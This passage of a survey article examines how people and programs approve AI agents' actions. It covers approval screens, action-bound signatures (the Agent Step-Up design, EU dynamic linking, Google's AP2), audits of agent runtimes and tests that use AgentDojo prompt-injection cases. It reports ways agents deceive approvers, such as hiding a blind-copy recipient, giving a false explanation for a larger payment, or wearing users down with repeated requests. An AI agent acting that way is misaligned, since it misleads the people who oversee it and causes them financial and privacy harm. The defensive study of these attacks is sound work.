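Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new screen and 35 with the other. The averages in the paper imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers, so the new screen did not help participants catch more errors. They found the errors they did catch faster with the new screen, but were also more confident in their judgement when they missed one.

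The samples are small, and the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero. The interval for the rise in false confidence only just excludes zero. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference in accuracy that would appear if people checked less thoroughly.

The green ticks may help explain the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand but followed the agent's account of its work, so the screen showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. An approver who feels unsure might look again or ask a colleague, and a wrong tick removes the doubt that would prompt them to do so.

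In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and performance among 36 people working with a coding agent. Participants readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed, but they often missed silent faults while remaining highly confident. They ran general checks that could not expose the fault, and some saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Access to evidence is not always enough, because people also have to know which evidence matters.

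### When a summary helps

The ledger and the checklist summarised an agent's work from different sources. The ledger is designed to use a monitor that records the agent's actual calls and their effects, and never reads the agent's description of them. People who used the ledger had confidence that matched their accuracy somewhat better than people who used the log did. The two studies differed in too many ways to show that the source caused the difference in results, but a checklist copied from the agent's account cannot reveal that the account is wrong.

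An accurate summary may do little good if the screen also shows the agent's own explanation. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver that believed the agent's text whenever it appeared on the screen. A trusted display protected this approver only when the system left the explanation out.

Recorded events can be incomplete too. In the ledger experiment, the researchers assumed that every statement on the screen was correct. When they tested the monitor separately on 120 violations, it flagged 107, marked six as having too little evidence to judge, and missed seven. With part of the records missing, it caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. The researchers therefore recommend that the screen show where evidence is missing. They have not yet tested whether people notice when the statement itself is wrong, which they call a necessary next study.

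A summary is also more useful if it states the action's result. An approver can compare "this file contains raw invoice rows" directly with an instruction to send totals only. With a log, the approver has to find the entry about the rows and connect it to the attachment. In the longest tasks (12 steps), participants approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. This fits the idea that stating the result spares approvers that work, but the numbers are too small to prove it.

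The best evidence on whether easy checking matters comes from a maze experiment. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 731 people to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong a fifth of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route as an explanation, and this route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

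In the largest mazes, drawing the route on the maze made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. In the smaller ones it made no clear difference, probably because people could easily solve those themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route, but people given them accepted wrong exits about as often as people given no explanation. Following the directions took almost as much work as solving the maze. In a further test with 15 people, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit.

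Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Consistent with this, participants accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. A maze is simpler than an agent's work, and a line through a wall is unmistakably wrong, so an approval screen is unlikely to eliminate errors. But the result helps explain why a link to one relevant log entry could be more useful than a link to the whole log.

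Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, propose something similar for pull requests. They would give reviewers short summaries extracted from the record of what the agent read, changed, ran and abandoned, with each item traceable to the steps it came from. They describe a plan to test this with reviewers but have not yet reported results.

For the Harlow Paper payment, a summary of this kind might state that the company has never paid Harlow Paper at account 60428817, and link to the last payment, which went to 71350942. The payment system would generate the summary from the company's own ledger, not from the agent's text or the altered invoice. The approver would not need to know to check account numbers, and could confirm the mismatch in a few seconds.

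### The cost of a longer screen

However, showing approvers more detail can hide the one fact that matters. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw how it was calculated, for instance by adding $350,000 for each bathroom.

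A few of the apartments were very unusual, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced them far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected these prices less than people who saw only the prediction, although the workings should have helped them notice why the prices were wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted the first group from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, about half the participants saw a message pointing out the combination whenever an unusual apartment came up. Among them, the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared.

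The disadvantage was also absent in the third experiment, where people made their own estimates before they saw the model. This supports Tufano and colleagues' suggestion that code reviewers should read a change before seeing the automated comments. An approver could similarly look up the expected account number before opening the agent's request.

Longer screens also take more time to read. In the ledger study, the log added about 22 seconds to the typical decision. Over a session of 50 prompts, that comes to almost 19 minutes, and people who already approve prompts out of habit are unlikely to spend that long. The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so the experiment can't show whether they would still have been reading the log by the fiftieth.

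Length seems to hurt programs' performance much less. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tested automated reviewers on design documents that left out decisions made in an earlier conversation. Reviewers with only the document detected 62.4% of the omissions, while those that also had the transcript detected 94.8%. With longer transcripts, they still detected 124 of 135 omissions. A program could therefore read the whole history and show the approver only the few entries relevant to the decision, though the approver would then depend on the program's selection.

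A program can also reduce the number of decisions that reach a person. When the ledger's monitor could block actions itself, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52, and a second agent did so in 7, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The monitor also blocked every action it lacked the evidence to judge, and when records were missing, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending those cases to a person instead, with a note of what evidence is missing.

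## Binding an approval to the action that runs

Showing an action clearly on screen protects the approver only if the system then runs that same action. For online payments in Europe, the law makes the bank responsible for ensuring this.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

A European bank normally authorises an online payment only after checking two kinds of evidence that the customer is present, such as a password and a registered phone. This check produces an authentication code. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) ties the code to one payment, a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. It may accept the code only for the amount and payee the customer agreed to, and a change to either makes the code invalid. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's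 screen from tampering throughout. Under Article 4, the bank can accept each code only once.

Suppose the company that owes Harlow Paper £4,200 paid it under these rules. If software replaced the account number after the payer approved the payment, the bank would reject the code. But following the rules would not reveal to the payer that a fraudster had altered the account number on the invoice.

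The regulation does not specify how a bank identifies the payee. Some authentication devices accept only digits, while European account numbers also contain letters, so someone asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether part of the number was enough. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* states that the code can include a meaningful part of the account number, or none of it, as long as the bank still meets all the requirements of Article 5(1). A shortened account number is therefore acceptable in the code if something else ensures that changing the payee invalidates the code.

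For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, but the regulation does not mention the amount for each payee. Moving £1,000 from one supplier to another in the same batch would change neither the total nor the list of payees. Reading every line is hardly realistic when a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers, as a question to the EBA describes.

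Banks may also skip the check in some cases, such as when the payer has already listed the payee as a trusted beneficiary. This standing permission is narrow. If Harlow Paper's usual account were listed, a payment to the fraudster's account would still require approval.

### The Agent Step-Up design

An agent's actions often have more parts than an amount and a payee. An email has recipients, a subject, a body and attachments, and any of them can be wrong. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published a design called Agent Step-Up (ASU) that applies dynamic linking to every argument of a tool call. The design combines existing methods, and they built a working version to test it.

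1. The agent sends its call to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that holds the credentials for email, payments and other services. The agent can attach an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, called the canonical form, and computes its SHA-256 hash, *h*.
3. The gateway consults a policy that tells it to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. If it has to ask, it stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
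4. The user opens the approval page on their phone. The gateway sends this page directly to the phone and draws it from the stored call.
5. If the user accepts, the phone signs with a passkey, a private key that it uses only after checking the user's fingerprint, face or PIN.
6. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the call it stored in step 3. If the agent sends different arguments this time, the hashes don't match and nothing runs.

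The phone signs a value computed from *h* and four other items:

*c* = H(*label*, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*).

Here *id* is the reference number, *n* is a random value for this request, and *g* is the hash of any standing permission the user grants at the same time. The label marks the value as an ASU approval. The gateway writes these items as named fields before hashing, which avoids the ambiguity that let a bidder open one commitment as either £830 or £8,300.

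The approval page's title lists every recipient, account and file that the call would affect. The page displays invisible characters as visible codes, and separates names the agent chose from the page's own labels so that the agent can't imitate a trusted label. The agent's explanation appears in a closed box marked as untrusted.

For the altered Harlow Paper invoice, the title would contain account 60428817. The gateway also checks whether each recipient is new, so it could warn that the company had never paid this account. The approver might still accept, since suppliers sometimes change banks, but the warning would give them a reason to phone Harlow Paper first.

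A user can also tick "allow similar" to create a standing permission. The gateway, not the agent, writes the permission's terms. The amount can vary up to a limit and some free text can vary in length, but the recipient, account and file must stay the same. The permission covers one tool in one session, and it expires after a set time or number of uses.

This adds little delay. On a laptop, the gateway typically took 3.5 milliseconds to prepare a request for approval and 3.4 milliseconds to check the signature.

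### Canonical form, single use and expiry

Software can write the same payment with the amount before or after the payee, with an extra space, or with 4200 as 4200.0. Each version has a different hash, so without a canonical form the gateway would reject approvals for payments that had not changed. ASU uses a published standard that fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers. ASU also converts file names to full paths and email addresses to lower case, so that two names for the same thing produce the same hash.

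A canonical form must also prevent two different actions from looking the same. ASU rejects any argument not listed in the tool's definition and allows only one amount and one currency per call, so an approver never has to work out which of two amounts the payment service will use.

Small differences in format can change an action's hash. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's approval software wrote decimal numbers in Python's format. Three of their five sample numbers would have had a different hash in software written in another language. Such a mismatch blocks a valid approval but does not let a wrong action through.

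The system must also hash the action that will run. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes an early version of a system that checked only the hash of the agent's stated intent, so nothing tied the approval to the command that ran. The system's developers concluded that the check has to cover the exact bytes about to run. A later version that allowed approvals to be reused blocked 77.8% of attempts in their test. Limiting each approval to a single use raised this to 100%.

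To stop an old approval from working again on an identical payment, ASU gives each request its own reference number and random value. It also marks the approval as used, in one indivisible step, so if two copies of a request arrive at the same moment, only one can run.

Approvals also need to expire because the facts behind them change. A manager might approve the Harlow Paper payment on Monday, and a colleague might pay the same invoice by hand on Tuesday. If the agent's payment runs on Friday, it matches the approval exactly, but the company has paid twice. The thieves who took over Drift in 2026 benefited from signed approvals that stayed valid indefinitely. A short expiry reduces the risk of acting on an outdated approval, but it does not check whether the invoice is still unpaid.

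### A correct signature on the wrong approval

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, to test whether ASU works as intended. They assumed a completely hostile agent that chooses every call, writes any explanation, sees all the gateway's replies and can send the gateway any message. Tamarin checked 53 statements about ASU and several weaker designs, for any number of sessions, and every result matched their expectations.

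Two of the statements sound almost the same:

- If a call runs, the user's device signed the hash of that call.
- If a call runs, the user approved that call.

For a design in which the agent writes the text on the screen, Tamarin proved the statement about the device and disproved the one about the user. It got the same two results for ASU when the user relied on the agent's explanation instead of the rest of the screen. In the attack it found on ASU, the call pays 500 to an attacker, but the agent's explanation is "send 5 to alice". The user reads this and accepts. The device signs the hash of the payment of 500, and the gateway runs the payment that was signed, which is not the one the user meant to approve.

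An outside investigator would also conclude from the signature that the user's key was used to authorise the payment of 500. Unless the system had kept the text shown on the screen, its records would be evidence against the user the agent had deceived.

| Approval design | User approved the call that ran | Device signed that call's hash | Approval works only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Step-Up | Proved | Proved | Proved |
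| Same binding, but the agent writes the screen text | Disproved | Proved | Proved |
| Approval of a whole run or session | Disproved | Disproved | Proved |
| "Yes" typed in the agent's chat | Disproved | Not applicable | Proved |
| Agent Step-Up without marking approvals as used | Proved | Proved | Disproved |

The proof that an ASU user approved the call that ran depends on three assumptions.

The user must base the decision on the part of the screen that the gateway draws, not on the agent's explanation. A user who reads only the explanation is no better off than if the agent had written the whole screen.

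Only the user may register the first passkey for their account. If the agent could register one, it could approve its own calls.

The page that asks for the signature must display the same call that the phone is about to sign. A passkey signs a value without displaying it, so the user depends entirely on the page to see what they are approving. Bybit's signers had hardware devices with their own screens, though these were hard to read. If the gateway served an ASU user a false page, the user would have no second display to check.

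When Kodathala and colleagues removed any one of these three assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The proof that each approval works only once does not depend on any of them. Good engineering can make the assumptions about registration and the page more reliable, but whether people read the right part of the screen has to be tested.

### Fifteen language models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues gave approval requests to 15 language models from nine companies, since some products already use models as approvers. They did not test any people. Each model saw the user's original instruction and decided whether to allow the agent's action. Twenty-three requests were harmful, and 11 were harmless but looked somewhat suspicious, such as an unusually large payment that the user had asked for.

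In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent prepares the email but adds a blind copy to a stranger. The agent's description gives the correct file, subject and recipient but leaves out the blind copy. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only this description, and one wrote in its approval, "The action matches the user's request exactly". All 15 refused it when they saw a faithful display of the call, with both recipients in the title.

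| | Agent's description | Faithful display |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Range across the 15 models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |
| Range across the 15 models | 0% | 0% to 39% |

The 30% figure is a poor measure of the models' ability. In some cases a harmful request and a harmless one came with exactly the same description, so no approver could have told them apart. But models caught 96% of requests involving lookalike web addresses from the description alone, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address in it. The models used the facts on the faithful display when they had them, which is the more informative result.

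The models did worst on requests where the agent had replaced a detail with a plausible alternative, such as an account number with two digits swapped. They refused 88% of these with the faithful display. The near matches that fool people comparing fingerprints can evidently fool models too, though less often.

Most refusals of harmless requests resulted from the test's design, in which the researchers replaced the text of messages and files with placeholders. The faithful display showed these placeholders, but the agent's description did not. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the model gave the placeholder as a reason. Without those 88, models would have refused about 2% of harmless requests. Placeholders can't explain the models' success with harmful requests, because they would still have caught 92% even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

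A fuller display may still cause problems in ordinary use, because it gives the approver more details to object to, including harmless ones that look odd.

The models could also compare each action with the user's instruction. In the Harlow Paper case, the instruction might only be "pay the March invoice". The agent would follow it by paying the account printed on the altered invoice, and nothing in the instruction would contradict the display.

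### If the approver trusts the agent

Kodathala and colleagues also tested programs that imitated different kinds of approver on 609 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hostile text tries to redirect an agent. In every case, the agent claimed to be carrying out the user's task but asked to do something else. When the agent wrote the approval screen, 54% of these attacks succeeded. With ASU, 3% succeeded against a simulated approver that compared the whole display with the task. These were actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as opening a web page.

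With a simulated approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, ASU made no difference, and 54% of attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation from the screen reduced this to 5%. The 15 language models behaved more like the careful approver. Removing the explanation changed at most two of each model's 34 decisions. Human approvers could fall anywhere between the two simulated ones.

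Leaving out the explanation therefore seems safer when the display is clear without it. But some actions need an explanation. An approver who sees a request to delete a folder may not know the reason for it, and a faithful display of the call can't show that reason.

Another simulation compared the full display with one that showed only the payee and the amount, much as the European dynamic linking rule requires. The agent described its actions truthfully, but the simulated approver sometimes overlooked differences. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the shorter display and 6% with the full one, because the shorter display left out things like an email's text or extra recipients. For banking tasks, the shorter display did nearly as well. In the test with false explanations, the approver that compared everything on the screen let through 1% of attacks with the shorter display and none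 with the full one. The European rule suits payments, but a similar rule for other actions would have to cover more fields.

### Limits of the second device and of prompts

ASU sends approval requests to the user's phone because the agent can't reach it. In the simulations, the phone gave no measurable benefit over an equally faithful screen on the computer where the agent runs. Results were identical in every AgentDojo case and in 137 of 140 other comparisons. The remaining three differed because of standing permissions, not the phone.

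The main argument for approving actions on a separate phone is that it still works if the computer is compromised. The experiments could not have shown this advantage, because they never let an attacker interfere with the computer's screen. Another argument is that the phone's signature lets an outsider verify who approved the action. An organisation that needs neither benefit could start with a screen on the computer that shows the action faithfully, which is cheaper.

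Standing permissions, which let an approver "allow similar" actions, helped some simulated approvers and hurt others. In the one scenario that used them, they reduced the share of attacks that a fairly attentive approver let through from 20% to zero. For a careless approver, they raised it from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

Agents can also wear people down with repeated requests. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. In simulations, a hostile agent that kept asking eventually got an approval in 45% to 60% of sessions with these limits, and in all sessions without them. These figures depend on guesses about how often people overlook a problem, but they suggest that the limits reduce the danger without removing it.

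### What ten agent runtimes do

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes to find out how much of this protection developers get by default. They tested nine and read the code of the tenth. They could measure binding in eight cases.

| Result | Runtimes |
|---|---|
| Approval bound to the call | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval for running code, the Model Context Protocol's Python kit |
| Partly bound | Google's Agent Development Kit |
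| Not bound | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's approval step |

The four in the last row did not ensure that the arguments at execution were the ones the person had approved, though Kodathala and colleagues rated CrewAI's gap as minor. Google's kit did check this, but only as reliably as its stored session data allowed.

Other protections were rarer. In five runtimes, an approval had no random value or expiry of its own, so whether it could be used only once depended on the saved state of the agent's run. The researchers could test for a limit on the number of waiting requests in seven runtimes, and none had one. As far as they could tell from the documentation and code, none produced a signed record that an outsider could check.

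These findings describe the default behaviour of particular versions, and developers can add the missing checks. The audit also left out Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which are among the most widely used coding agents.

Adding the check in one place may not be enough. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from a project that adds agents to a web publishing system, reports that one of the project's approval screens checked the hash of what the person had reviewed and another did not. The software could also run a destructive call even if it had failed to save the record of who approved it. The project decided to put both checks in the shared code that all its screens use.

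Wang (2026) found in *Approval Laundering* that even binding an approval to all the recorded fields of a call does not limit what the call sets off when it runs.

This gap narrows if the approver decides after the command has run but before its results become permanent. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a language model receives the command and a report of its effects. If the model allows the command, the system keeps the state that the command has already produced. The approver therefore judges effects that have already happened, and the command does not run a second time, when its effects could differ. The report can still miss later effects, such as a change that takes hold when the computer next starts. The model is therefore instructed to look for delayed behaviour and not to treat a lack of observed harm as proof of safety. Like YoloFS, such a system cannot recall a sent email or reverse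 a payment.

### Google's payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) extends binding to purchases that involve several companies. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop signs a statement of the items and prices, and the agent drafts two documents called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these items, and the payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that it may pay for them. Both contain the hash of the shop's signed statement, so neither works for a different purchase.

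The agent cannot sign for the user. The user approves the mandates on a "trusted surface", which AP2 defines as a secure interface that displays the mandate's content. This interface must not use a language model.

Like a sealed bid, a purchase is easy to guess from its hash, so AP2 requires the shop to use a type of signature that includes fresh randomness, and the hash covers the signature as well. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes a related standard that requires the same canonical form that ASU uses.

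A user can also approve a purchase before the agent has found it. The user signs an "open" mandate with conditions, such as which items and shops are acceptable, and the agent later signs a "closed" one for a particular purchase. The shop and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the conditions and must reject any condition they do not recognise. In an example in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the open mandate for a pair of limited-edition gold trainers expires after an hour.

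A user who approves an open mandate approves a set of possible purchases rather than a specific one. The agent can choose any purchase that meets the mandate's conditions, so the conditions have to include everything that matters to the user.

AP2's binding held up in all the tests that Kodathala and colleagues ran, but the display was weaker. The sample screen identified the payee by a name the shop had chosen, while the mandate used the shop's identification number, so two payees could look the same. Spending limits across several purchases worked only if the developer kept a running total.

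In the specification's example of a user approving a purchase, the sale of a $150 rabbit, the agent similarly assembles a request in which the text for the confirmation screen is separate from the mandates. The user is safe only if the trusted surface makes sure that the text matches the mandates.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) examines how false information in a product catalogue or another tool's output can influence the agent's choice before the user signs. The result can be a valid set of mandates for a purchase the user did not intend, because the signature protects whatever choice the agent was misled into making. The altered Harlow Paper invoice is the same kind of problem.

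AP2 may become part of a wider standard. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is writing specifications for purchases by agents, and Google and Mastercard have both contributed designs. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported in April 2026 that a working group would review the designs and develop them further.

### Microsoft's approvals and signed mandates for agents

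Microsoft's design, part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, covers tool calls in general. Microsoft (2026) offers the toolkit as a way to enforce fixed rules on agents while they run. Kodathala and colleagues considered the design the strongest outside one they tested. Its hash covers the whole action, each approval works once, and the system blocks the action if a check fails.

Microsoft's toolkit leaves the approval screen and any limit on the number of requests to the application that uses it. The approver also does not sign the action, so an outside investigator would have to rely on the organisation's records. The IETF draft specification *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes signed approval receipts that people could check without relying on the operator or the agent's software.

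The toolkit does not accept a language model's answer where a rule requires human approval. This keeps a person responsible for the decision, but it does not necessarily catch more harmful actions. In Anthropic's trial, the automated approver blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) combines broad and specific approvals. A person uses a passkey to sign a mandate that lists the services an agent may use, the actions it may take, and when the permission ends. Routine actions within the mandate need no further approval. For a high-risk action, such as publishing software, the person gets a summary on their own device and signs the hash of that one action. If the agent passes work to another agent, the new mandate can only be narrower.

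The software that runs the agent fills in the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't misstate where the request is going. But the person still reads a summary, and unlike ASU, the design has no detailed rules to ensure different actions always look different on the screen. Ganesan has not yet built a full version, so nobody has measured how well it works.

### Proofs that an action follows a policy

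A binding approval still depends on someone judging the action correctly. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a mathematical proof that its action follows a written policy. The receiving system checks the proof and rejects the action if the check fails. It does not have to trust the agent or repeat the agent's calculations.

Gabbay's method turns a policy into arithmetic, with zero meaning that the action complies and any positive number meaning that it does not. Suppose the company's policy is to pay Harlow Paper only at account 71350942, and never more than £5,000 at a time. Let *a* be the account number in the proposed payment, and let *L* be 0 if the amount is within the limit and 1 otherwise. The policy becomes

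(*a* − 71350942)² + *L* = 0.

Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both are zero. Addition therefore means "and" here, while multiplication means "or". A policy that allowed a second account *b* would replace the squared term with (*a* − 71350942)² × (*a* − *b*)².

For the fraudster's account, 60428817, the difference is 10,922,125 and its square is about 1.2 × 10^14. The agent could not produce a valid proof, so the payment would fail. If the policy contained only the £5,000 limit, the payment would pass, because a proof shows only that a payment follows the policy, not that the policy is adequate. Gabbay makes the same point and adds that the proof does not rule out errors in the software that translates the policy into arithmetic.

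If the company can see both the payment and its own ledger, it can compare the two account numbers directly, without a proof. Proofs are useful when the checker isn't allowed to see some of the data, or when repeating the check would take too long. For example, a bank could use a proof to confirm that a payment goes to an approved supplier without seeing the company's list of suppliers.

Gabbay's proposal sets out the mathematics and a plan, but work to turn it into a practical system is still in progress. Many policies will also be hard to write as equations. A rule about account numbers is easy, but an instruction to send an auditor "summary totals only" first needs a precise definition of a summary.
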